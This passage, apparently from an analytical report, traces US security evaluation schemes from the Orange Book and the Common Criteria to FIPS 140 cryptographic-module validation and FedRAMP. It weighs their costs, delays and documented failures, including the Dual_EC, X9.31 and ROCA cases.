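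Lipner thinks the case for success is stronger if the goal was to get vendors to include security controls than if it was to produce high-assurance systems. Most major vendors sought C2 evaluations, and the features are common today, but he considers it an open question whether vendors would have introduced them without the Center and whether the Center's particular interpretations were worth the cost. He judges the Orange Book negatively overall, partly because the government was too small a market to change how vendors built products. He also lists access controls that customers never used among its dead ends. Faigin similarly suspects that most people have never changed the access settings in Windows or looked at the event log.

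A reader who had worked in the field from about 1982 to 1990 replied to Faigin's post with a different account of the benefits. In his view, "C2 by '92" did nothing to deliver assurance through evaluated products, because they were few and years behind the market, and many had rated configurations that nobody could use. He thought the benefit came from NSA evaluators teaching commercial engineers about security, knowledge the engineers took with them when they changed jobs. He was proud of this work and had no way of measuring its effects, so his account can't settle the question. But this influence could have been considerable, and it wouldn't appear in a count of evaluations.

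The evidence suggests that the policy encouraged vendors to get ratings and perhaps sped up the spread of the more mundane C2 features. It is much weaker evidence that the policy is why modern operating systems have logins and file permissions.

### The Common Criteria

The Orange Book's replacement grew out of a trade problem. Only US vendors could use the Center's evaluations, so other countries set up their own, and a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to have its products evaluated twice. In the early 1990s, governments began discussing a shared scheme, which became the Common Criteria and replaced both the Orange Book and Europe's ITSEC. By February 2006, the agreement to recognize one another's certificates had 22 members.

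Vendors were already paying for their evaluations by then. The Center originally evaluated products for free, but by August 1999, according to the US programme's *Frequently Asked Questions (V4)*, vendors chose a laboratory that the NSA had authorized and negotiated the price with it. The Common Criteria programme in the US also used commercial laboratories. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology founded in 1997, reviewed the laboratories' results and issued the certificates.

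The Common Criteria also separated features from assurance, as European critics of the Orange Book had wanted, so a bank could in principle get high assurance without military labels. A vendor writes a "security target", which sets out what it claims the product does and how thoroughly the laboratory should examine it, on a scale of seven assurance levels. Buyers can write a "protection profile", a set of requirements for a type of product, which vendors can choose to meet.

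Because of this flexibility, a certificate no longer had a fixed meaning. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that a certified product has met its own security claims but isn't necessarily secure. If the laboratory found a flaw in a feature, the vendor could fix it or remove the feature from the evaluation. A buyer therefore had to read the security target and couldn't just ask for a class, as with the Orange Book. Faigin adds that some basic protections in the Orange Book, such as keeping users' authentication data safe, are no longer explicit in the Common Criteria, although people tend to assume they are still there.

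C2 continued as the Controlled Access Protection Profile. The profile covered inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security, so the protection it offered was about as limited as C2's.

### A rule about buying

In January 2000 the government adopted NSTISSP No. 11, a purchasing rule. From 1 July 2002, any commercial product that provided security functions had to be evaluated before an agency could acquire it for a national security system. The rule covered products such as operating systems, for which security is only one function among many. Agencies could accept a certificate from NIAP or from another country in the Common Criteria agreement, or a validation under FIPS 140, the standard for cryptographic modules.

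The new rule set stricter requirements for products than NTISSP No. 200 but applied to fewer systems. It covered only national security systems, which hold classified information or serve intelligence, military command or weapons. The 1987 policy had also covered sensitive unclassified data on other systems, but the new rule let agencies choose whether to buy evaluated products for that data. The rule also exempted anything an agency had acquired before July 2002, and officials could defer compliance case by case if the evaluated products didn't meet the need or weren't up to date.

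Vendors responded quickly. GAO reports that NIAP's list grew from about 20 evaluated products in January 2002 to 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. This growth fits the timing of the purchasing rule much better than the Orange Book totals fit that of "C2 by '92". However, vendors may also have sought certificates for their value in 21 other countries, and GAO didn't try to separate the two effects.

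Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 told GAO that they had benefited, and 11 said that the list had helped them decide what to buy. But 10 complained that the listed products weren't the latest versions, and seven couldn't find the kind of product they needed.

Delay was the main reason for these complaints. Vendors typically spent about six months preparing documents before a laboratory could begin testing, and NIAP's validators then had to check the results. NIAP lost about ten validators in fiscal 2005, and each replacement took one to two years to train. Five to seven new products entered evaluation each month, so the 142 in progress equalled at least 20 months of new entries. Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006) reports that the analyst John Pescatore thought certification was often too slow for defence and intelligence agencies, the customers required to use it. Helmut Kurth,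 who ran a testing laboratory, answered that testing could take as little as two to four weeks, and that vendors should have products evaluated during development. His company sold evaluations, but the second suggestion was practical, and GAO found a vendor already following it.

Evaluation costs depended on the laboratory, the assurance level and the product's design. A vendor that put all its security functions into a few modules could sometimes limit how much code the laboratory had to examine. This gave vendors a small financial reason to follow economy of mechanism, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. But vendors often paid more because they included features in the evaluation that agencies didn't need.

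The benefit to the government is hard to judge. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product and that an average evaluation led to two or three fixes. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed software. But NIAP had never collected figures on flaws and fixes, because the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors. GAO recommended that NIAP consider publishing summary figures. Without such figures, nobody could tell whether the flaws fixed were serious, or whether the vendors would have found them on their own for less money. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins and a prominent critic, conceded in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that evaluation had some benefit and was no worse than other kinds of inspection, but said that it was "not cost-effective".

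### The retreat from evaluating whole operating systems

The governments that ran the Common Criteria eventually adopted a view similar to Shapiro's. Lipner writes that from the late 1990s independent researchers kept finding security holes in commercial products, and that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. He gives no figures, and the comparison may be somewhat unfair, since widely used products attract more attackers and were also more likely to be certified. Still, some national schemes began to question the process as early as 2005, and the members later concluded that detailed examinations based on extensive design documents brought no benefit.

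In early 2014 NIAP announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, which had been the Orange Book's central purpose, didn't improve security enough to justify their cost. NIAP would instead limit evaluations to tightly specified tests of particular features. In 2015 Lipner described the same approach across the Common Criteria, with narrow requirements for each feature and set tests to check that it works.

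Vendors had complained since the 1980s that they couldn't predict what evaluators would demand, and fixed tests largely solve that problem. Fixed tests also take less time and produce results that buyers can compare. But testing whether a feature works is easier than judging whether the rest of the design would let an attacker get round it, and NIAP had largely stopped trying to make that judgment for operating systems.

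## FIPS 140: how cryptographic modules are validated

Since 1995, laboratories have tested products against FIPS 140, a federal standard that covers only the part of a product that encrypts data. They had been running these narrow tests for nearly twenty years when NIAP adopted the same approach for operating systems. The first version of the standard, FIPS 140-1, appeared in 1994, when the Orange Book was still in use. Vendors can now submit new modules only under the third version, FIPS 140-3.

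### The module and its boundary

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that performs encryption and holds the keys. According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, a module may be a complete product, such as a smart card, or a component inside a larger one. The line around the module is called its boundary, and a validation covers only what is inside.

*FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an independent blog post by 808bits, explains what validation does and doesn't cover. Inside the module's boundary, the algorithms must be approved and work correctly, the module must be able to erase its keys, and it must test itself when it starts. The laboratory doesn't examine the application that calls the module, the rules about who may use it, or how its owner looks after the keys.

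A validated module can still be used insecurely. For example, the entry for a Go library in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), an online register that NIST keeps up to date, includes a warning that there is no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside the module. If a program supplies a key that anyone could guess, the library will still encrypt the data correctly with it, and the library's certificate will remain valid.

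The same limit applies to any product that contains a validated module. NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module properly. The vendor may advertise "FIPS 140-3 Inside" but may not call the whole product validated. Calling the product "compliant" means only that the vendor believes it meets the standard.

NIST advises buyers to ask the vendor for a signed letter stating that a validated module provides all the cryptography in the product, and to check the certificate number and version against the register. A laboratory has tested the module, but only the vendor attests that the product uses it for all its cryptography.

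### The four security levels

Each module gets an overall level from 1 to 4. The examples for Levels 2 and 3 come from Mittelstand Cafe's German trade notice *Industrielle SSDs mit FIPS 140-3* and a statement by the manufacturer Crypto4A (2026). Keyfactor's vendor guide *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* describes Level 4.

| Level | Main requirements | Example product type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms that work correctly; no physical protection for software | The Go software library |
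| 2 | Visible traces if someone tampers with the device; access according to the user's role | An encrypted solid-state drive |
| 3 | Strong protection against physical tampering; users identify themselves individually; secure handling of keys | A hardware security module, a device that guards keys for banks and governments |
| 4 | Physical protection designed to resist advanced attacks | A hardware security module for especially valuable keys |

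The levels differ mostly in how well the module resists an attacker with physical access to it, and a Level 4 device doesn't necessarily use stronger encryption than a Level 1 library. An organization that keeps its servers in a guarded room can therefore reasonably choose Level 1.

### How the standard became binding

NIST set up its validation programme with Canada's Communications Security Establishment on 17 July 1995, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*. FIPS 140-2 replaced the first version of the standard on 25 May 2001. Federal agencies in both countries accepted validated modules for protecting sensitive information.

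The Computer Security Act of 1987 provided for binding standards but allowed waivers where compliance would harm a US agency's mission or cost it too much. The Secretary of Commerce could delegate the power to grant these waivers to agency heads. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) replaced the 1987 act and did not include a waiver provision.

NIST now tells agencies that they must meet FIPS 140 to comply with FISMA. It regards data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected plaintext, however good the encryption is. The standard applies only if an agency decides that its data needs encryption, in which case the agency must use a validated module.

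FIPS 140 is a much stricter rule than "C2 by '92" because it has its own test and agencies can no longer waive it.

### From the laboratory to the certificate

A vendor first needs certificates showing that the module's encryption algorithms produce the right results. The Go library's entry, for example, cites algorithm test A8028 for several ways of using AES, the standard federal cipher. NIST stresses that these certificates aren't enough on their own.

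An accredited private laboratory, paid by the vendor, then tests the module as a whole. NIST's *IUT List* names the modules at this stage, but NIST has no detailed information about them until the laboratory submits its report. US and Canadian government reviewers then examine the report, send comments to the laboratory, and issue a certificate once they are satisfied.

As under the Common Criteria, vendors can choose their laboratory, so they have the same incentive to find an undemanding one. The government review reduces this problem somewhat. If someone later produces specific evidence that a validated module violates the standard, the reviewers can remove its certificate from the active list and investigate how the laboratory tested it.

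sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which draws on dated copies of NIST's list, records what happened to a module from Intel called the FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module. It spent at least 341 days on the list, not counting its time in the laboratory beforehand.

| Stage | Began | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for review | 7 June 2025 | 250 |
| Under review | 12 February 2026 | 50 |
| Laboratory answers comments | 3 April 2026 | 40 |
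| Reviewers consider the answers | 13 May 2026 | 1 |
| Finalization | 14 May 2026 | Under 1 when the record ends |

So the module spent almost three-quarters of the time waiting for its review to start. The government may not have caused all of that delay, because a review can't begin until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee, and the record doesn't show when Intel's laboratory paid. But there was certainly a backlog. In July 2026 FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud security, counted 285 modules in review and 234 in laboratory testing, and acknowledged the backlog in its advice to suppliers.

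The queue was shorter by the end of November, when NIST had 181 modules on its list and displayed 172 of them. Intel's was no longer displayed, presumably because it had received its certificate. Only 13 of the displayed modules were waiting for review. Nine of those had been waiting for less than five weeks, and the other four, all encrypted drives from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. A wait of 250 days was therefore no longer typical, although some reviews had been open since the summer and dozens of modules were back with their laboratories, which had comments to answer.

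The certificate covers a specific version of the module and, for software, the operating environments in which the laboratory tested it. It normally stays active for five years. The Go library's certificate runs until 12 November 2031. Any change to the code creates a different version, which is a serious problem when the change is an urgent security fix.

### What a validation costs

In 2014, NIST charged from $4,250 at Level 1 to $11,000 at Level 4 to review a new module, according to its *2016-2014 Notices*. NIST's *Archived Notices* gives fees of $8,000 for Level 1 and $10,000 for the other levels from October 2018. NIST charged another $3,000 or $4,000 for reports that took extra time because they were complicated or badly prepared, which gave laboratories some reason to prepare them well.

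These amounts are trivial for a vendor with millions of dollars of federal sales. The vendor pays the laboratory separately, and each laboratory sets its own price. The vendor also has to pay its own engineers to prepare the module and answer the reviewers' questions.

Delay can be a greater burden than any of this, and part of it falls on customers. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) follows OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many other products build on. In April 2025 its developers released a version with two new algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers. The matching certificate arrived in November 2026, about 19 months later, and vendors still had to build the validated version into their products and test it. Customers who had to use validated modules therefore waited for a type of encryption that browsers already offered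 everyone else.

Hurst also found that only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026 covered either of the new algorithms.

A vendor can avoid most of the work by embedding a module that another organization has already had validated. If the vendor needs a certificate in its own name, it can sometimes get one for the same unchanged code, and OpenSSL now offers this service. The Orange Book had no real equivalent, since its operating-system ratings applied to a whole system on particular hardware. Under FIPS 140, a small company can meet the cryptographic requirement without designing any cryptography, which probably helped the standard spread.

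### How far the standard spread

Certificate numbers give a rough count of validations over time. The encryption company WinMagic (2026) received number 209 in May 2002 and number 699 in 2006, and it announced number 5214 in May 2026. These numbers imply about 30 certificates a year at first, 120 a year between 2002 and 2006, and 225 a year over the next two decades. The numbers had passed 5,600 by the end of November 2026, so the rate rose sharply around the change of standard.

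The Orange Book program completed 76 evaluations in fifteen years. A cryptographic module is much smaller and easier to test than an operating system, so the comparison makes FIPS 140 look better than it should. Certificates reissued under other vendors' names also inflate the FIPS 140 total. On the other hand, one certificate can cover a module used in many products, and NIST says these products inevitably outnumber the modules on its list.

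Foreign governments adopted much of the standard too. Canada took part from the beginning, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, now contains the requirements. State and local election officials in the US encounter FIPS 140 through voting machines. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) confirms that the voting systems the commission certifies need modules with active validations.

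In November 2026, NIST's review queue included a module from Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. The US defence act for fiscal 2019 bars federal agencies from buying Hikvision's equipment, and NIST warned in 2018 that validation wouldn't exempt equipment from that ban. Hikvision presumably wanted the certificate for other customers.

Evidence about commercial buyers comes mostly from companies with products to sell. The German notice about encrypted drives, written for a distributor, claims that tenders and certifications in fields such as medical technology, energy and transport often call for validation. The evidence is thinner for banks. Crypto4A points out that hardware security modules protect banking transactions, but this doesn't show how many banks insist on a FIPS certificate when they buy one.

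Embedded Computing Design's *Digi DAL OS Solutions Gain FIPS 140-3 Validation* (2026) reports that the router manufacturer Digi put a validated module into its ordinary range instead of making a special government edition, so hospitals and financial firms can buy the same routers as federal agencies. However, customers must switch on the FIPS functions, and those who don't may get little from the validation.

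Some customers apparently want the certificate more than the validated configuration. A sales engineer at a large maker of hardware security modules told 808bits that over 90% of customers who bought FIPS-enabled devices ran them with FIPS mode off. This figure is a second-hand remark from one unnamed person, and the real share could be much lower. If it is roughly right, far fewer organizations use the cryptography as the laboratory tested it than sales of validated products suggest.

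### The move to FIPS 140-3

The Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes few major technical changes. The biggest difference is that the standard now refers to ISO/IEC 19790 instead of spelling out its own requirements. The Federal Register notice (2019) explains that companies now build, market and use commercial cryptography globally.

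NIST accepted the first FIPS 140-3 submissions in September 2020 and phased out submissions for new FIPS 140-2 certificates, ending them on 1 April 2022. Existing FIPS 140-2 certificates could stay active until they were five years old or until 21 September 2026, whichever came first. Those still active on that date would move to NIST's historical list.

NIST wrote its statements about the final step before it happened. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* says agencies could use active FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems until 21 September 2026, after which the certificates would move to the historical list. The schedule on NIST's transition page gives 22 September. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), a specialist blogger's article published on 21 September, treats the change as taking effect that day.

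The move didn't revoke the certificates or make it unlawful to run the modules. NIST distinguishes three kinds of certificate, each with different purchasing rules.

| Certificate | New systems | Existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Agencies may buy and use the module | Agencies may buy and use the module |
| Historical | Agencies "should not include" the module | Agencies may still buy it, and may keep using it after assessing the risk |
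| Revoked | The certificate can't show compliance | The certificate can't show compliance |

This is less strict than NIST's earlier policy. When NIST introduced the five-year limit on certificates, it told agencies not to use the historical list for procurement at all. An agency that runs an older system can now buy more of the same FIPS 140-2 product for it, possibly for years.

Fewer modules were available for new systems. *NIST CMVP Data API*, an unofficial copy of NIST's records, listed about 1,070 active modules under the two standards combined in April 2026, while FedRAMP counted 614 certifications under FIPS 140-3 in July. At least about 450 of the April modules must therefore have depended on the old standard. Even after a rush of new certificates, Hurst counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December, about a fifth below the April total.

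Keyfactor warns vendors that new federal business now depends on an active FIPS 140-3 certificate. The warning is fair, but it makes the rule sound firmer than NIST does. FISMA removed the power to waive the standard, but an agency that assesses the risk and keeps using a historical module is in much the same position as one with a waiver, except that its module once passed the tests.

Other programmes also made allowances for suppliers waiting for validation. FedRAMP let cloud companies without an approved replacement either stay on the historical module or move early to one still awaiting its certificate, but declined to advise them which was better. Whichever they chose, they had to track the choice as an open vulnerability.

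The U.S. Election Assistance Commission had a harder problem, because a manufacturer could begin developing a voting machine with an active module that moved to the historical list before the machine was certified. Replacing the module would be slow and expensive, and NIST no longer accepted historical FIPS 140-2 modules for re-evaluation. In June 2026 the commission agreed to consider such machines case by case, with a written justification from the manufacturer and a recommendation from the testing laboratory. This applies only to applications submitted before 1 January 2027.

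## FIPS 140: what validation caught and what it missed

The best evidence that FIPS 140 made products safer is the number of faults that vendors had to fix to get a certificate. In 2002 Annabelle Lee, who ran NIST's validation programme, said 80 of 164 modules submitted for testing had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) also gives her count for individual algorithms. NIST later published percentages in its *CSD 2004 Annual Report* and in two handouts from 2011, *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* and *ITL's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*.

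| Year | Modules with security flaws | Algorithm implementations with security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 80 of 164 (49%) | 88 of 332 (27%) |
| 2004 | 48% of the first 200 | 27% |
| 2011 | 61%, sample size not given | 8%, sample size not given |

The first two rows probably describe mostly the same modules. Even so, the US Common Criteria programme never collected such figures at all. Vendors corrected the flaws during testing, so agencies got better modules than the vendors had first submitted.

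NIST claimed in 2004 that without the programme the government would have had "only a 50/50 chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography". That assumes that every module that passed was correct and that vendors would otherwise have sold the modules unchanged. Some vendors, though, may have skimped on their own checks because they knew a laboratory would test the modules. The figures also don't separate serious flaws from trivial ones.

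NIST doesn't explain why the share of faulty algorithms fell so far while the share of faulty modules rose. Developers may have learned to run the algorithm tests themselves before paying a laboratory. Laboratories also tested the later modules against a newer version of the standard. The early algorithm figures probably omit some algorithms, because until about 2004 NIST had no tests for several approved ones, including RSA and the random number generators. For those, it accepted the vendor's word that the code was correct and noted this on the certificate.

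Algorithm tests check that code carries out the standard's formulas correctly, which covers only a small part of what goes wrong in practice. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) examined the recorded vulnerabilities of six cryptographic libraries and classed 27% as cryptographic errors. Among the 56 most severe under an older scoring system, two were cryptographic, and under a newer system the share was 11%. The study isn't about certified products, but it suggests that a library could pass every algorithm test and still have most of the kinds of fault that attackers exploit. Validation of a whole module also includes some inspection of source code, according to NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, so the laboratory may find other errors inside the module's boundary.

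### The USB drives

In December 2009 the German security firm SySS published a way to read encrypted USB drives from SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston without the password. Owners typed their password into a Windows program, which then sent the drive an unlock command. Schneier on Security's *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* explains that this command was always the same string of characters, whatever the password, and worked on every drive of that type. SySS wrote a small tool that altered the program in memory so that it sent the string even after a wrong password.

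The SanDisk and Verbatim models had FIPS 140-2 certificates, but reports differ on whether Kingston's did. IEEE Spectrum counts them as certified, while Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) mentions Kingston only among the makers of uncertified drives. Kingston recalled its drives. SanDisk and Verbatim issued software updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that both companies maintained that the hardware was sound.

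NIST agreed with them in its initial analysis, blaming the software that authorized decryption, which was outside the module it had certified. The laboratory had checked the encryption and, since these were Level 2 devices, whether tampering would leave visible traces. PTTP Systems pointed to the tampering requirement in a blog post about why the testers had missed the fault. Certification did not depend on whether the Windows program used the password properly.

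This is probably right about the certificate, but it understates the flaw in the drives. If SySS described them correctly, the drives themselves unlocked for anyone who sent the string. Someone who buys an encrypted drive with a government certificate can reasonably expect the certificate to cover whether the drive needs the password to unlock.

### Approved generators that were unsafe

Validation checks a module against the standard, so it can't protect anyone if the standard approves something unsafe. The standard twice approved unsafe random number generators. Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers to make keys, and it usually gets them from a generator that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. An attacker who can predict the sequence can often work out the keys.

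Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four random number generators in a NIST standard. It computes its output from two fixed points on an elliptic curve, and whoever chose the points could have kept a secret that lets them predict that output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked suggested that the standard was designed with this backdoor, and suspicion fell on the NSA. *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations* (Cohney, Green and Heninger, 2018) notes that nobody can verify the allegation from the outside. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had put malicious Dual_EC points into its VPN products, which probably let an eavesdropper decrypt customers' traffic.

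Developers could have avoided the suspect points by generating their own, but OpenSSL's laboratory told it that a module had to use the published points to comply with FIPS 140-2. A developer who included Dual_EC and wanted a certificate therefore had to choose the less safe option. OpenSSL says it included Dual_EC because a sponsor asked for all four generators, whereas Edge (2014) writes that any library seeking validation had to include it.

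OpenSSL's version turned out not to work at all. FIPS 140-2 required a generator to compare each block of output with the previous one, in case it had got stuck. The first block has nothing to be compared with, so the software stores it for the next comparison and doesn't output it. OpenSSL's code failed to update the generator's internal state after doing this, so in normal use the generator reported that it was stuck and produced nothing.

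The code had nevertheless passed the algorithm tests several hundred times, counting later validations and new platforms. Those tests compare a generator's output with known answers, and discarding the first block would have caused a mismatch. OpenSSL therefore ran the tests in a special mode that kept the first block, in which the code worked. Stephen Checkoway and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins found the bug in 2013, after NIST had withdrawn its support for Dual_EC. Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's validations, concluded that nobody had ever used OpenSSL's Dual_EC code, and wrote that validation testing "isn't very useful for catching 'real world' problems".

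The older X9.31 generator did more demonstrable harm. It was on the government's approved lists in some form from 1992 to 2016. It has a secret key K that never changes and a seed V that changes with every block. To produce block number i at time T<sub>i</sub>, it takes three steps, where E<sub>K</sub> means encryption with K and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit:

1. Encrypt the time: I<sub>i</sub> = E<sub>K</sub>(T<sub>i</sub>).
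2. Combine the result with the seed and encrypt again to get the output: R<sub>i</sub> = E<sub>K</sub>(I<sub>i</sub> ⊕ V<sub>i−1</sub>).
3. Make the next seed: V<sub>i</sub> = E<sub>K</sub>(R<sub>i</sub> ⊕ I<sub>i</sub>).

An attacker who knows K and sees two blocks in a row can calculate the seed between them in two ways: by applying step 3 to the first block and a guess at its timestamp, or by running step 2 backwards from the second block and a guess at its timestamp. If the two results match, both guesses are right, and the attacker can predict later blocks. Cryptographers had known since 1998 that the generator was unsafe without a secret K, but NIST's documents never specified how a vendor should choose it.

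Cohney and colleagues read the public certification documents of hundreds of products that used X9.31. The documents for twelve products described a K written into the source code, where anyone who took the product apart could find it. In version 4 of FortiOS, the software in Fortinet's VPN gateways, K was a sample value from NIST's own testing specification. The researchers recovered the generator's state in under a second and decrypted a VPN connection in seconds. An internet scan found more than 25,000 vulnerable machines.

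They demonstrated the attack only on FortiOS, and one of the other vendors replied that the only fixed key in its module was for self-tests, so the number of vulnerable products may be lower than twelve. The finding is still embarrassing for the programme. No test of the output could have revealed the fault, because the output looks random to anybody without K. The validation documents did reveal it, but the standard gave the reviewers no reason to object.

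### Faults the tests did not reach

In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a fault that made a widely used library from the chipmaker Infineon generate weaker RSA cryptographic keys than it should have. Yubico reported in *Security advisory YSA-2017-01* (2017) that the fault affected the smart card and email encryption functions of the YubiKey 4, a small device for logging in.

A weak RSA key encrypts and decrypts just as well as a strong one, so a test that checks only for correct results won't detect the weakness. ROCA was visible in the statistical properties of the public keys. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) automatically linked ROCA to 16 certificates and found another 119 that referred to them. These were Common Criteria certificates, so the case is evidence about laboratory examinations of cryptographic hardware in general more than about FIPS 140.

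The certificates were also little help in identifying affected products during the emergency. In June 2017 an Austrian health provider reported the problem to EU governments in a memo naming two certified products. The Estonian government learned only in September that its national identity cards were at risk, shortly before an election in which people could use them to vote online. Its cards used a different certified chip with the same library. Janovsky and colleagues found that following references from the two products in the memo led to more than a hundred certificates, but not to the one for Estonia's chip. An expert could find that certificate only by starting from every chip that contained that version of the library.

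Two years later Yubico found a fault in the YubiKey FIPS, the edition it sold to customers who needed validation. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019) explains that the device ran its required self-tests at each power-up and left some predictable data from them in the buffer that supplied random numbers. The first operations after power-up used that data. In some digital signatures, up to 80 of the 256 bits that should have been random were fixed, and an attacker who collected several of these signatures might have been able to reconstruct the private key.

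The generator itself worked, and the device's random numbers were fine once it had used up the leftover data. A laboratory that tested the generator would therefore have seen correct output. To find the fault, it would have had to examine what the device's applications received just after power-up. Yubico found no sign that anyone had exploited the fault.

No other Yubico product had the fault, so customers who had bought the ordinary version were safer in this respect. A 2007 fault in an OpenSSL module had a similar cause. The software needed a predictable mode for the tests, and outside that mode its generator didn't get the fresh random data it needed. Duchovni (2007), in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*, argued that this sort of mistake was to be expected, because testing a generator means adding code that makes it predictable and then testing only the predictable version. The self-test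 requirement adds code where a small error can expose keys, though three cases from two suppliers don't show that self-tests do more harm than good.

### Do certified products have fewer vulnerabilities?

Individual failures are weak evidence of how certified products do overall. Janovsky and colleagues collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates to look for a pattern. Their software matched product names and versions with the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of security flaws. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89% of them correct.

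At least one vulnerability was on record for 362 certificates, about 7% of the total. That is a lower bound, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database, and smartcard makers rarely report flaws there. About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product got its certificate. Some of those products may have included a fix by then, but the certification documents don't record this. The most common types of flaw, such as buffer overflows, were much the same as in open-source software.

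The study also tested whether products that were evaluated more thoroughly had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. It used a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. A product's assurance level had almost no correlation with its number of vulnerabilities (−0.02) and a correlation of −0.28 with their average severity. Six of the nine specific assurance requirements that the researchers tested, including test coverage and vulnerability assessment, had correlations with severity between −0.24 and −0.35.

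Janovsky and colleagues call those six relationships strong, which seems to overstate them. The relationships may reflect the kinds of product that vendors submit at higher levels as well as the evaluation itself. The study had no comparison group of uncertified products, and its figures don't cover FIPS 140 certificates, although the same software collects them. So it provides some evidence that closer examination goes with less severe flaws, but it can't show whether certified products are safer than uncertified ones.

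Defenders of validation usually say that it sets a tested minimum and was never a guarantee. In its 2004 report, NIST described the aim as giving agencies "a minimum level of assurance" that a product's security claims are valid. On this view, a fault outside the boundary, or one that no test covered, doesn't count against the programme. This defence is a reasonable answer to ROCA and at least a partial one to the USB drives. It works less well for X9.31, where the documents recorded the fixed keys, or for Dual_EC, where a laboratory insisted on the suspect points. With its 50/50 claim in the same report, NIST also treated passing the tests as proof of correct cryptography, which is more than a minimum.

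### Fixing a validated module

A certificate covers one version of a module, so it no longer covers the module after a security fix. When OpenSSL announced the bug in its Dual_EC random number generator, it published a one-line patch but warned that anyone who applied it would no longer have a validated module. Nobody needed Dual_EC, so OpenSSL did not fix the bug and began removing the generator instead.

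The 2007 fault was more serious because people were using that generator. Marquess (2007) announced that he couldn't patch it in the usual way and that discussions about an acceptable fix had already taken several days. He had no idea when approval would come and called the process "glacially slow". In the meantime, a federal user could keep the validated module with its weak random numbers or switch to a repaired one without a certificate. Under NIST's present rule, data encrypted by the repaired module would count as plaintext.

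For a while, YubiKey customers had an even worse choice, because neither the old version nor the repaired one had a valid certificate. Yubico began shipping repaired devices on 30 April 2019, but by 13 June the old version's certificate had been revoked and the new version was still waiting for its own. FedScoop reported that Yubico would replace the keys of federal civilian agencies and their contractors. An agency that accepted the offer at that point got a safer device, but not yet a validated one.

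Vendors can change a certified library's code if they go through retesting and review, so Edge overstates the problem when he writes that certified libraries "cannot change a single line". *OpenSSL FIPS Object Module*, the sec-certs record for OpenSSL's module, lists 28 validation dates between 2012 and 2018. That number doesn't show that security fixes were easy, because many of the updates probably added new platforms, a change that OpenSSL describes as quick and affordable in the module's entry on NIST's register.

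NIST has tried to make some changes cheaper. When it withdrew X9.31 and other old generators, it waived its fee for vendors that submitted a module with a newer generator in their place. But vendors had to pay the fee if they included any other security update, which gave them a reason to postpone other fixes. In 2016 NIST introduced the five-year limit on certificates, partly to encourage upgrades. The limit eventually removes old modules from the active list, but it doesn't help users who need a fix immediately.

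The more ambitious plan is to automate validation. NIST (2025) called the existing process "heavily manual", and NIST (2026) acknowledged that reviews had struggled to keep up with faster software releases. Both documents are drafts, and the project leaves out physical tests for now. Automation could considerably shorten the wait for a repaired module. It wouldn't necessarily find more faults, since OpenSSL's broken generator would still have passed a faster version of the same algorithm tests.

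FedRAMP created its allowance for suppliers awaiting validation to deal with expiring certificates, but the same approach would suit an urgent repair. A cloud company could run the fixed code immediately and track the missing validation as an open vulnerability, so the agency would know the code was not yet validated.

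## FedRAMP: one security review for many agencies

In 2011 the Obama administration told federal agencies to use cloud services whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. A cloud service runs on the vendor's computers, so an agency that uses one has to trust the vendor with its data. At first each agency checked vendors for itself. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reports that agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. A vendor with ten federal customers could go through ten reviews of the same product. The administration created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to review each service once and let every agency use the result. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's purchasing, runs the program.

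### The parts of the review

For most of its history FedRAMP has had six parts:

1. **Control baselines.** These are fixed lists of security measures for services at the Low, Moderate or High level, depending on how much harm a breach could do. The current version is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue it draws on.
2. **Third-party assessor.** An accredited private firm tests the service against the baseline. The vendor chooses and pays the firm.
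3. **Agency authorization.** An official at an agency that wants the service, known as the sponsor, studies the evidence and accepts the remaining risk.
4. **Central review.** FedRAMP's own staff check the package of documents. The public FedRAMP Marketplace lists the services that have passed and those still in progress.
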